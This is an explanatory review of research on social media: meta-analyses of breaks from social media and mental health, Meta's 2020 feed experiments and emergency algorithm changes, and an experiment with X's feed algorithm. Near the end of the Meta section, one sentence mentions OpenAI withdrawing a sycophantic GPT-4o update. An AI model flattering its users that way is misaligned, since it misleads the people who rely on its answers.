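With proper weights, the average effect in the ten longer trials fell from 0.20 to 0.18, with an interval from −0.005 to 0.360. Rausch and Haidt then published their own weighted average of 0.16, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.26. Their interval is probably narrower because they analyzed the ten trials separately, whereas Jané had assumed that true effects vary by the same amount in every group of studies.

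Jané also objected that they had chosen the two-week cutoff after the results were known. In *A Response to Jonathan Haidt's Response* (2024), he changed it from "two weeks or more" to "more than two weeks", and the average fell to 0.098. However, his code lists two trials by Hunt and colleagues as lasting one week, whereas Stein's list gives three and four weeks. Both found above-average benefits, 0.23 and 0.37 SD, so the drop would have been smaller if Jané had included them. His general warning still holds, because an analyst who can move the cutoff after seeing the data can often find one that suits them.

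The two sides also disagreed about the longest trial, in which students limited Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes each per day. It found no benefit after ten weeks. Rausch and Haidt wanted to exclude it because the students moved to messaging apps and their total screen time went up. Jané wanted to keep it because the students used less social media and a benefit might fade over time. The trial is a fair test of limiting three apps but, like the 2020 Facebook experiment, a poor test of spending less time on a phone.

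Jané announced in *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this* (October 2024) that he would recalculate the effects on depression and anxiety from scratch. The first results, which he posted on a page called *The Effect of Social Media Reduction on Depression and Anxiety*, suggested a small early benefit that had nearly vanished by the fourth week. But the code divided by people's average scores at the start instead of the standard deviation, so those numbers are unusable. According to a later version of the page, the team took the analysis down because of concerns about data quality.

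### Length of the break or type of outcome?

In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed Ferguson's data without seven studies that had not asked anyone to cut down. On average, breaks of less than a week worsened mental health by 0.175 SD, while breaks of a week or more improved it by 0.156 SD. The best length might be about three weeks. Jané had criticized an earlier version of the paper for relying on Ferguson's faulty effect sizes and for using another arbitrary cutoff.

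The shortest trials also measured different things from the longer ones. After one day without social media, researchers might ask people how good their day was, while after three weeks they are more likely to use a depression questionnaire. Stein's original critique, *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* (Shores of Academia, 2024), sorted the trials by both length and outcome. Among trials that measured depression or anxiety, the average effect was 0.25 SD for one-week breaks and 0.27 SD for longer ones. Among one-week trials that measured only other kinds of well-being, it was −0.21 SD. On these numbers, the choice of outcome makes a large difference in one-week trials, while length makes almost none among trials that measured depression or anxiety. However, each group contains only three to seven trials, and the scores are Ferguson's.

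A made-up example shows how such choices change an average. Suppose there are only three trials:

- 300 people quit for one day and rate their day 0.20 SD worse.
- 100 people cut down for three weeks. Their depression improves by 0.40 SD and their loneliness doesn't change, which averages to 0.20.
- 1,600 people quit for four weeks, and every outcome improves by 0.10 SD.

| Results included | Average if each trial counts equally | Average if each person counts equally |
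|---|---|---|
| All three trials, all outcomes | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Only the longer trials, all outcomes | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Only the longer trials, depression | 0.25 | 0.12 |

Two analysts could average the same three trials and get 0.03 SD and 0.25 SD without either making an arithmetic mistake. A random-effects average usually falls between the two.

### Later meta-analyses

Newer meta-analyses start from fresh searches instead of Ferguson's spreadsheet, and they differ in what they include. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) included only studies in which people gave up social media completely, and looked only at good mood, bad mood and life satisfaction. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) included randomized trials of quitting or cutting down, with any measure of subjective well-being.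 *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (2025) required a validated depression questionnaire before and after the break. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a preprint from June 2026, accepted any restriction of at least 24 hours if the control group had no restriction.

| Meta-analysis | Trials | People | Average benefit in SD (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
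| *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* | 10 | 4,674 | No significant effect on any of the three outcomes |
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 | 5,544 | Well-being 0.17 (0.08 to 0.27) |
| *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* | 10 | 1,491 | Depression 0.25 (0.10 to 0.41) |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35 | 7,160 | Depression 0.22 (0.12 to 0.32), anxiety 0.19 (0.05 to 0.34), well-being 0.36 (0.10 to 0.63) |

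A fifth analysis, *Am I Happier Without You?* (Liu, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), also found a small benefit across 20 trials. Some of the programs it covered included counseling or cognitive behavioral therapy, which may account for some of the benefit.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The one meta-analysis that found no significant effect left out depression and anxiety, as well as every trial in which people only cut down. Its average, from ten studies, may still be compatible with the effect of 0.17 that Burnell and colleagues found. Complete abstinence may help less than cutting down because people also lose contact with friends. In the depression trials, cutting down had an average effect of 0.33 SD and quitting had no significant effect, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

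The newer work doesn't settle whether break length or the outcome measured matters. Burnell and colleagues found almost the same benefit for positive measures such as life satisfaction (0.17) as for negative ones such as depression (0.18), which counts against Stein's contrast. Longer breaks were associated with larger benefits for depression in the 2026 preprint, but not in the 2025 analysis of depression trials. Break length wasn't randomized across trials, so long trials may differ from short ones in other ways. Randomly assigning people to breaks of one day, one week or one month would be a better test.

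### Why small trials may find larger effects

The 2020 Facebook experiment began with 19,857 people, nearly three times as many as all 35 studies in the 2026 preprint combined. It found an effect of 0.06 SD. The positive meta-analyses in the table found effects on well-being or depression about three to six times as large, but there are reasons to think part of the gap is not real.

The average effect across small trials will be too high if researchers or journals leave some nonsignificant trials unpublished. The 32 trials that Burnell and colleagues analyzed had about 173 people each, or roughly 87 per group, so a difference had to reach about 0.30 SD to be significant. The 2025 depression analysis checked for missing trials with weak results, which lowered its estimate only from 0.28 to 0.25. But this kind of check has limited ability to detect missing trials when the analysis includes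 only ten.

Demand effects are another possibility. In *Declaration of Christopher Ferguson in Support of Plaintiff NetChoice’s Renewed Motion*, a statement for a lawsuit against a California law, Ferguson (2024) argues that participants can easily guess what the researchers expect. Allcott and colleagues reduced this risk in 2020 by having the control group leave the platform for a week as well. Few small trials do anything similar. *The Impact of Social Media Use Interventions on Mental Well-Being*, a review of 23 studies, rated 22 of them as low quality, largely because of how they selected participants and because they did not hide who was in which group.

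Some trials also drop people who fail to cut down on social media, which can make a break look more helpful than it was. Only four of the ten depression trials kept those people in the analysis.

But some of the gap may be real. Many small trials limited several platforms at once, while the 2020 experiment removed one and let people spend the time on others. It could also have missed a benefit from the first week, when its control group was off the platform too. The participants also differed. Those in Burnell and colleagues' trials were 23 years old on average, and 70% were women. The largest effect among the depression trials, 0.86 SD, came from the only one that required participants to have symptoms of depression. A broad sample of Facebook users includes many people who feel fine and have little to gain.

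No one has measured how much each of these differences contributes. The 2020 experiment is the best available guide to the average effect of giving up Facebook alone for a few weeks, but it is a much poorer guide to what would happen if a depressed 20-year-old cut back on every platform.

### What 0.06 SD could mean

Allcott and colleagues compare the 2020 result with two benchmarks. The average psychological intervention improves people's emotional state by 0.27 SD, and five extra weeks away from Facebook produced about 22% of that improvement. Young people's emotional state declined by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022, about six times the effect of leaving Facebook. The experiment covered adults of all ages for a few weeks and did not measure the effects of a whole generation growing up with social media, so the second comparison doesn't mean that Facebook caused a sixth of the decline.

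Ferguson would dismiss such an effect. He argues in his declaration that effects below 0.21 SD are too small to distinguish from "methodological noise", and that large samples make this noise look significant. He is right that the effects are small, since an effect of 0.06 SD accounts for about 0.1% of the differences in how people feel. But a large sample reduces random noise and doesn't reduce bias, such as a demand effect, so his argument works only if the experiment has a bias about as large as the effect. This is possible, but the 0.21 threshold doesn't establish it, and Jané found no good theoretical or practical reason for that threshold.

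Even if the average effect is accurate, very different situations could have produced it. Suppose that 10% of users are distressed enough to have a serious problem, and that distress follows a bell curve. The cutoff for a serious problem then lies 1.28 SD above the average. If leaving Facebook lowers everyone's distress by 0.06 SD, the cutoff lies 1.34 SD above the new average. The share of people with a serious problem falls from 10% to 9%, even though nobody would notice the change in themselves.

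Now suppose that leaving lowers distress by one standard deviation for 6% of people and does nothing for the rest. The average effect is still 0.06 SD, whoever those people are. If they are a random cross-section of users, only about 1% of them would still have a serious problem, and the overall rate would fall from 10% to 9.5%. If they all come from the most distressed tenth of users, the overall rate would fall to about 4.7%, which would be a major improvement in public health.

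Detecting such differences requires even larger samples. In the cross-section case, people's scores would be about 3% more spread out in the group that left. Detecting that would take roughly 10,000 people per group, more than twice as many as detecting the average effect. Running separate trials with the people most likely to be affected is cheaper. The 0.86 SD effect among students with symptoms of depression suggests that they might benefit much more than others, though it comes from one small trial. None of the ten depression trials studied people who use social media compulsively.

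Small average effects could matter because more than five billion people have a social media account. Reducing the share of users with a serious problem by one percentage point would mean 10 million fewer people with one per billion users. The 2026 preprint estimates that a short reduction in social media use worldwide could plausibly prevent 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms and 15.4% of cases of anxiety symptoms. This estimate assumes that the larger effects found in small trials, mostly of college-aged volunteers, would hold for everyone else. It also ignores interference, the possibility that the effect would be larger or smaller if everyone cut back at once.

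The opposing argument is that scale multiplies the drawbacks of leaving social media as well as the benefits. People who left Facebook also knew less about the news, and some lost a way of keeping in touch. The gain might fade after a few weeks. If it reflects a small bias in the estimate, multiplying it by a billion users would count many people as helped who were not. Ferguson argues that the focus on social media distracts policymakers from better-supported causes of distress, such as abuse and conflict at home. Burnell and colleagues found a benefit but call it "only weak support" for restricting social media use.

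Whether an effect of this size is worth acting on depends partly on what one would have to give up. Someone who organizes their social life through Facebook has little reason to leave for an average gain of 0.06 SD. For a company choosing between two equally profitable versions of a feed, the same gain could be a good reason to pick one. But *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that engineers and regulators can't act directly on the average effect of deactivation, because it doesn't show which part of the product to change.

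## Meta's 2020 feed experiments and the emergency changes made during them

In the same project as the 2020 deactivation experiment, Meta and the outside academics ran three experiments that changed people's feeds. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, they gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts from the Facebook feeds of a second group, and showed a third group fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. All three changes altered what people saw, but none had a detectable effect on polarization. Critics later pointed out that Meta had made dozens of temporary changes to Facebook during those months, so the experiments did not test its usual algorithm.

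### Who controlled the research

The project began in early 2020, when researchers at Meta (then called Facebook) approached Social Science One, an organization that helps academics study social media companies. Two professors who chaired its committees, Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, picked the other outside academics, for a team of 17. Meta had no say in the choice. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two sides divided the work. The academics proposed questions, and Meta's staff advised on which designs were feasible. Together they settled on four topics: knowledge and misinformation, polarization, political participation, and trust in democratic institutions. A few academics led each paper and had final say over its analysis plan and text. They registered the plans in advance, which made it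 hard to change the questions to fit the results.

Meta recruited most of the participants, changed their feeds, collected the logs and kept the data. NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys. Meta's staff also wrote the code that turned raw logs into tables and ran most of the first analyses. The academics reviewed the code and inspected anonymized samples or totals over a shared screen. Where possible, they reran the analyses on a secure Meta system.

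Meta could not block publication, and it could ask for changes only to protect private information or meet legal obligations. For the misinformation paper, it asked the academics to correct how they described Meta's data on race and its penalties for repeated misinformation. The academics took no pay from Meta for the project, but nine of the 17 declared research grants from Meta for other work.

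### A chronological feed for three months

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the chronological feed experiment. Around 40,000 volunteers on the two platforms took part, according to the news story *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023). Andrew Guess, one of the lead authors, told Grossmann in *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* (2023) that the team chose a chronological feed because it follows a simple rule that everyone understands. Facebook had once used such a feed, and some campaigners wanted it back.

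People who got the chronological feed spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram and liked and commented less, so the algorithm was evidently good at keeping people on the platforms. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that they spent 36% more time on TikTok (about two extra hours over the whole study) and 20% more on YouTube (about six extra hours).

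The chronological feed had mixed effects on what users saw. On Facebook, it raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds, from a base of less than 3%, and also increased the share of political content. But it cut the share of uncivil content by almost half.

The two groups did not differ significantly in their views on issues, their feelings about the other party, their political knowledge or their turnout. The researchers had predicted that the chronological feed would make people less polarized, less informed about the campaign and less active in politics.

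### Fewer reshares and fewer like-minded sources

In the second experiment, the team removed everything that friends, groups or Pages (public profiles for organizations and celebrities) had reshared. This had a smaller effect on use. The control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user, and the group without reshares spent 64% more, or about 5% less than the control group. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that participants saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and that their political opinions did not detectably change. They also knew less about recent events, although it is uncertain whether this would hold for all users. Most political news on Facebook arrived through reshares, as Guess explained to Grossmann, and more of it came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so removing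 reshares took away more good information than bad.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the worry that people on social media live in echo chambers. Facebook's software estimated the political leaning of each of 23,377 participants and of the accounts they followed. It then ranked all posts from like-minded sources, political or not, lower in the feeds of half the participants. The team used the strongest setting that would not leave some people's feeds nearly empty. On a typical day, people in the treatment group saw 255 posts, 92 of them from like-minded sources, compared with 143 of 267 in the control group.

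| Facebook feed | Content from like-minded sources | Content from sources on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Usual algorithm | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% |
| Like-minded sources moved down | 36.2% | 27.9% |

Sources with no clear leaning replaced more of the like-minded content than sources on the other side did. People who got this feed also saw slightly less incivility and misinformation and spent about as much time on Facebook as before. They were more likely than the control group to react to the like-minded posts they did see.

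### What the results rule out

Nyhan and colleagues can rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more, in either direction, on all eight of their main measures of political attitudes. Seven estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth, which combined people's votes with their opinions of the candidates, was 0.056 SD (range 0.001 to 0.111) and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. It also ran against the echo chamber theory, since people who saw fewer like-minded posts voted slightly more in line with their ideology.

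The experiment could reliably detect an effect on feelings about the two parties as small as 0.019 SD among its participants, because it had a large sample and the researchers could adjust for answers people had given before it began. The chronological experiment was probably less precise. If its 40,000 volunteers were evenly split between two platforms and two kinds of feed, each comparison could reliably detect an effect of about 0.04 SD without that adjustment. Weighting the sample to resemble all users would make the estimates less precise.

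These results are averages, which could hide strong reactions in a small group. Nyhan and colleagues checked for this with 272 planned comparisons among subgroups, such as conservatives or people who had seen a lot of political content, and found nothing significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. But estimates for subgroups are less precise. Only about a fifth of Facebook users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources, so the people most at risk from an echo chamber were a minority of the sample.

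### Why beliefs might not follow exposure

A large change to someone's feed can change the politics they encounter only slightly. The like-minded experiment removed about 51 like-minded posts a day. Political posts made up around 7% of what the typical user saw, and Guess reports 13–14% for the control group in the chronological experiment. If like-minded posts were about as political as the rest, the change removed only four to seven political posts a day. People were also hearing about the election from television, friends and colleagues.

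The timing also made persuasion difficult, because most people have made up their minds by late September of a presidential election year. Three months is short compared with the decade or more that some participants had spent on Facebook, and switching off an algorithm may not undo its earlier effects. The chronological feed also changed several things at once. It showed people less incivility, which might have calmed them, but more political and untrustworthy content, which might have provoked them.

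The experiments also changed the feed for only a few people. Their friends kept the usual algorithm, which still influenced what those friends read and shared, and politicians and publishers kept writing for it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that the chronological experiment could not capture such "general equilibrium" effects. If ranking by engagement rewards people for writing angry posts, a participant with a chronological feed still sees those posts. This form of interference would make the algorithm look less harmful than it is.

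These explanations show why the experiments can't rule out that the algorithm polarizes people, but they don't show that it does. The experiments do make it unlikely that changing individual users' feeds in one of these ways would noticeably reduce polarization within three months.

### The emergency changes

A year after the results came out, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the control group's algorithm had changed during the study. Before the election, Facebook's staff had prepared 63 "break the glass" measures, emergency changes meant to slow the spread of harmful posts.

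González-Bailón and colleagues compiled a timeline of Facebook's emergency changes from a leaked congressional memo, news reports and a book. On October 9, Facebook turned on a "virality circuit breaker", which slowed the spread of links to unfamiliar websites that might contain misinformation. On November 5, two days after the election, it began moving down posts with keywords linked to claims of voter fraud, along with posts by people who had recently shared several false stories. On November 7, it began promoting news publishers with high quality scores over those with low ones. It withdrew all these measures between November 30 and December 10. González-Bailón and colleagues classify October 9 to December 10, about nine of the experiment's 13 weeks, as a period of intense intervention.

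Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to track how often people saw links to news sites. After the election, the share of these views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. This is the same difference as the two-thirds increase above, which uses the algorithmic feed as the baseline. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of this difference.

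A rough calculation shows how large that part could be. The algorithmic feed had about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes cut that number by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them (59 / 0.76). The usual algorithm would then have shown people 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less.

The real correction is probably smaller, because this calculation assumes that the changes lasted for the whole experiment and affected only the algorithmic feed. But the experiment started almost six weeks before the election, and some measures, such as requiring administrators to approve posts in certain groups, would also have reduced what reached the chronological feed. However, a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden part of the measures' effect, in which case 24% is too low. Bagchi and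 colleagues also compared time periods rather than randomly assigned groups, and they defined untrustworthy sources differently from Guess and colleagues.

Other evidence suggests that the measures mattered but doesn't show how much. González-Bailón and colleagues found that views of widely shared false posts fell from about 50 million a day in early July to almost none just before the election. Views jumped the day after the election, declined again, and then rose as Facebook withdrew the measures. But the pre-election decline began months before most of the measures did. Meta refused to give the outside academics details of the measures, partly because it feared that publishing them would make the measures less effective in the future. "Facebook pressed many buttons," David Lazer, one of the paper's lead authors, told Northeastern Global News, and the researchers can't tell which measures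 mattered.

### A valid comparison with an unusual algorithm

The random assignment remained valid despite the emergency changes. Both groups lived through the same election, and the only systematic difference was the feed the researchers assigned. The experiment therefore gives a sound estimate of the effect of a chronological feed compared with the algorithm Facebook was running that fall. But most readers wanted to know about the algorithm Facebook normally runs, which the control group did not have for most of the study.

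The emergency changes affect the finding about untrustworthy content most. They matter less for the finding about attitudes, because even the large gap in untrustworthy content between the two feeds had no detectable effect on attitudes. Still, the usual algorithm might polarize people in ways that the emergency version did not, for example by spreading more posts that incite violence. The same caution applies to the other two feed experiments, because all their participants also used Facebook while the changes were in force.

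In a published reply, Guess and colleagues agreed that readers should not apply the results to algorithms that Facebook used at other times, but maintained that their conclusions stood, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Their original paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That is a fair defense of the experiment but a weaker one of the paper, which did not mention the emergency changes, so readers could not know how unusual the comparison was. The editors of *Science*, which had published the paper, added an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024), to make the caveat more prominent.

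It is unclear how much the academics knew about the emergency measures at the time. In September 2020, Facebook told a newspaper that it had emergency plans but declined to discuss them. Meta told Holden Thorp, the editor in chief of *Science*, that it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor whom the team appointed to observe the project, told Thorp that the researchers had not discussed the measures much.

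Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a company could change its algorithm to look better while researchers are studying the platform. They offer no evidence that Meta did this, and Meta had another obvious reason to make changes, since incitement to violence and false claims of fraud were spreading quickly on Facebook. The same caveat would apply to the results whatever Meta's motive was.

A live product can change during any long experiment. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within four days, so a month-long trial of ChatGPT that spring would have averaged results from noticeably different versions of the chatbot. Researchers can use daily logs to compare two feeds before and after a known change. They can't make that comparison for attitudes if they measure them only after the election, as in the like-minded experiment.

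A better solution is a holdout group of randomly chosen users who stay on an earlier version or setting, so that researchers can measure the effect of a change by comparison. The 2020 team could have measured the effect of the emergency changes directly by keeping a third group on the September algorithm. However, Meta would have had to withhold protections against misinformation and incitement from those users during a tense election. A dated record of major changes would be easier to provide. Bagchi and colleagues want companies to disclose such changes consistently, and note that the public still doesn't know the timing and effects of most of the 63 measures.

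### "Independence by permission"

Wagner followed the project for three years, observing about 350 online meetings, reading drafts and emails, and interviewing people on both sides. His published verdict was that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but that the partnership should not be a model for others. He discussed this verdict in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. He wrote that the academics had "independence by permission from Meta".

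Meta described the arrangement more favorably in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), saying that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". Wagner agrees that they controlled the design, the interpretation and the wording. But they could only choose from what Meta allowed. Meta let them test a chronological feed, which Facebook already knew how to provide, but refused when some of them wanted to invent new versions of the feed that might reduce polarization.

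The academics also depended on Meta to tell them what data existed. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team asked for network data, which show who is connected to whom, and was told it could not have them. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. But several of the academics told Columbia Journalism Review that Meta had supplied virtually all the data they requested.

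Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers expected the feed experiments to show small effects and recommended finishing those papers first, with the good practical reason that experiments are quicker to analyze. But the first headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarization, and Nick Clegg, a Meta executive, said the papers added to evidence that its platforms' key features alone do not cause it. Wagner and *Science* both thought Clegg had gone beyond the findings.

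The dispute over Meta's influence has continued. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that relying on a company's categories and software makes findings hard to replicate. The like-minded experiment, for example, used Facebook's estimates of people's politics. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (González-Bailón and Lazer, 2025), two of the project's academics agree that companies have too much power over data but deny that Meta controlled how the researchers classified it.

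The partnership produced evidence that outsiders could hardly have obtained on their own. The researchers changed real feeds for three months, measured behavior from logs instead of relying on memory, and linked the logs to surveys of tens of thousands of people, so they could rule out fairly small effects on attitudes. But Meta decided which features they could test, which data they could see and how much they could learn about changes to the algorithm. It also decides whether anyone can repeat the work. Repeating the experiments in a calmer period would be the most direct way to find out how much the emergency changes affected the results, but according to the advocacy group Free Press, a Meta spokesperson told *WIRED* that the company did not plan to allow similar research in 2024.

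## Turning X's feed algorithm on and off

Participants in Meta's 2020 feed experiments were used to algorithmic feeds, so the researchers could test only the effects of removing or altering the algorithm. In the summer of 2023, four academics in Europe tested turning X's algorithm both on and off, without the company's help. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that turning the algorithm on moved people's opinions on several political issues to the right, but turning it off did not move them back. If this finding is right, the null results on Facebook and Instagram don't show that those platforms' algorithms never influenced anyone's politics.

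### Two tabs, two experiments

In 2023, X users could choose between the "Following" tab, which showed posts chronologically, and the "For you" tab, where an algorithm reordered posts, hid some and added others from accounts the user did not follow. Because users could switch tabs themselves, the researchers could run the experiment without access to X's software, just by paying people to stay on one tab.

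YouGov, a polling company, recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. After a first survey, a computer assigned each of 6,043 people to one of the two feeds with equal probability. They earned $2.50 for using that feed and returning for a second survey about seven weeks later, and 4,965 of them did. About 22% of each group dropped out.

In the first survey, 76% of people said they already used the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and 24% said they had chosen the chronological one. Each group became a separate experiment. Of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, 580 had to turn the algorithm on and 626 stayed as they were. Of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 had to turn it off and 1,918 kept it. Within each experiment, people were randomly assigned to switch or stay, but they had chosen their own starting feed, so comparing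 the two experiments is less reliable.

About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers checked this with a browser extension that some participants installed on their desktop computers for extra pay. It recorded which feed tab they were using and saved the first 100 posts that each of the two feeds would show them. Of the people who ran it, 89% were on the assigned feed. However, the extension did not cover phone use, and people willing to install it may have been unusually cooperative.

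### Opinions moved in one direction

Turning the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.25). It also moved an index of attitudes on policy and current news toward conservative positions by 0.12 SD (0.04 to 0.21). People gave more priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime (0.11 SD), were more likely to reject the criminal investigations into Donald Trump (0.08 SD), and moved closer to the Kremlin's position on the war in Ukraine (0.12 SD).

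The researchers detected no change in partisanship or affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one. They also found no significant effect on well-being, but that result is less informative because it doesn't rule out a harm larger than the 0.06 SD effect in the 2020 Facebook deactivation experiment. The published estimate and p-value imply a confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.10 SD, where positive numbers mean lower well-being.

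Turning the algorithm off moved the attitude index by only 0.017 SD, and this tiny shift was also toward conservative positions. Engagement fell by 0.06 SD, which was not quite significant. The raw answers to three of the questions show the pattern:

| Feed before and during the experiment | Prioritized Republican issues | Called Trump investigations unacceptable | Unfavorable to Ukraine's president |
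|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological, stayed | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological, switched to algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic, stayed | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic, switched to chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

After seven weeks, people who had turned the algorithm on gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along. People who had turned it off still gave those answers too. One would expect this if the algorithm changes opinions fairly quickly and the change lasts.

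But the argument depends heavily on the 626 people who never used the algorithm during the study, because only that group stands out. If chance had put unusually liberal people in it, the table could look the same. The researchers could not check this directly, because they asked about policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine only in the second survey, but they found that people assigned to the two feeds were similar in party and other traits at the start. The p-value for the index was 0.004, so such bad luck is unlikely.

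### How the effect could outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm changes whom people follow. It shows them posts by political activists they don't follow, and some users then follow those accounts. The chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so the activists keep appearing after the user turns the algorithm off. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, one of the researchers, calls this a "ratchet effect" in *Social Networks*, T-invariant's interview about the study.

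The extension provided evidence for the initial change in exposure. It collected about 270,000 posts from each type of feed, which the researchers classified with a language model. Activists wrote 22% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 27% in the algorithmic ones, while the share from news organizations fell from 27% to 11%. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1% and liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%. The algorithmic feeds were therefore only somewhat more conservative than the chronological ones, and still contained almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative posts.

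The researchers checked whom people followed using the public profiles of 2,387 participants who had shared their usernames. Turning the algorithm on raised the share of conservative activists among followed accounts by 0.18 SD (0.05 to 0.32). The share of liberal accounts did not change significantly, even though the algorithm also promoted liberal activists. People who turned the algorithm off followed much the same kinds of accounts as those who kept it on.

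The extension saved both feeds whichever one a person was using, so the researchers could also see what people would have seen if they had gone back to the chronological feed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who had turned the algorithm on had chronological feeds with 9.0 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts (2.6 to 15.5) and 6.1 points more from conservative activists (1.0 to 11.3) than those who had not. There had been no such difference before the experiment, so going back to "Following" would not have restored these users' old feeds.

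This is good evidence that the algorithm had a lasting effect on people's feeds, but the samples were small. Only 556 of the people who shared their usernames had started on the chronological feed. At the end, 599 people ran the extension, and if a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed, the comparison of reconstructed feeds involved about 150 people.

The evidence that these new accounts kept people's opinions from moving back is weaker. Nobody randomly assigned participants to follow activists, and someone whose views had already moved right might have followed conservative accounts as a result. Opinions may also last without reminders, since a person who has come to see immigration as a pressing issue can go on thinking so without reading about it every day.

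The experiment also had no group that turned the algorithm on and later off again. T-invariant's summary describes people who returned to the chronological feed and kept seeing the activists, but the researchers inferred this from two different groups. One turned the algorithm on and followed new accounts, and the other turned it off after using it for an unknown length of time.

It is also puzzling that the shift in opinion seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, whose feeds changed less. The conservative share of political posts in their feeds rose only from 52.4% in the chronological feed to 54.2% in the algorithmic one, while among Democrats it rose from 5.4% to 9.3%. Zhuravskaya's explanation is that people are hard to persuade of something they firmly believe to be false. That is plausible, but the sample was too small to test differences between parties reliably.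 In any case, an auditor who knew only how the feeds changed could not have predicted whose opinions would shift.

### Is the asymmetry real?

One result can be significant and another not, even when the difference between them is due to chance. Gauthier and colleagues test symmetry directly in their supplement, and the main results allow a rough check. If turning the algorithm off simply reversed the effect of turning it on, the two estimates would add up to about zero. Instead, they add up to 0.141 SD (0.124 + 0.017).

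The published p-values imply standard errors of about 0.043 for turning the algorithm on and 0.023 for turning it off. The standard error of the sum of the two effects is √(0.043² + 0.023²), or about 0.049, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.05 to 0.24. This interval is well above zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the asymmetry in attitudes. The same calculation for engagement gives 0.140 − 0.055 = 0.085 SD, with an interval from about −0.04 to 0.21. That interval includes zero, so the algorithm's effect on engagement may well be reversible.

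The experiment that turned the algorithm off had three times as many people as the one that turned it on, so a lack of data doesn't explain its null result either. Its interval, about −0.03 to 0.06 SD, excludes a reversal of more than about a quarter of the effect found when turning the algorithm on.

A harder problem is that people chose their starting feed. Those who had picked the chronological one were slightly older, more likely to be white and to have a college degree, and more likely to use X for news. They may also respond more strongly to any change in their feed. Gauthier and colleagues checked this by reweighting each starting group to match the other's social and demographic traits, and the results held. They also used traits measured at the start to predict who would be on the chronological feed. If those traits explained the asymmetry, people who resembled chronological users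 should have responded differently from others, whichever feed they started on. They found no significant sign of this.

These checks cover only what the surveys recorded. Someone who wants control over what they read might both choose the chronological feed and react unusually to being switched to the algorithmic one. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge this, and Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, raised the same concern in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Only an experiment that also randomized the starting feed could resolve this concern.

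Dropouts are a smaller worry. People who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to leave the study than those who did not (22.7% versus 20.9%). The researchers calculated how far the estimates could move if the missing people had been unusually conservative or liberal, and concluded that dropouts did not drive the results. Restricting the analysis to people whom the extension had observed on their assigned feed also made little difference.

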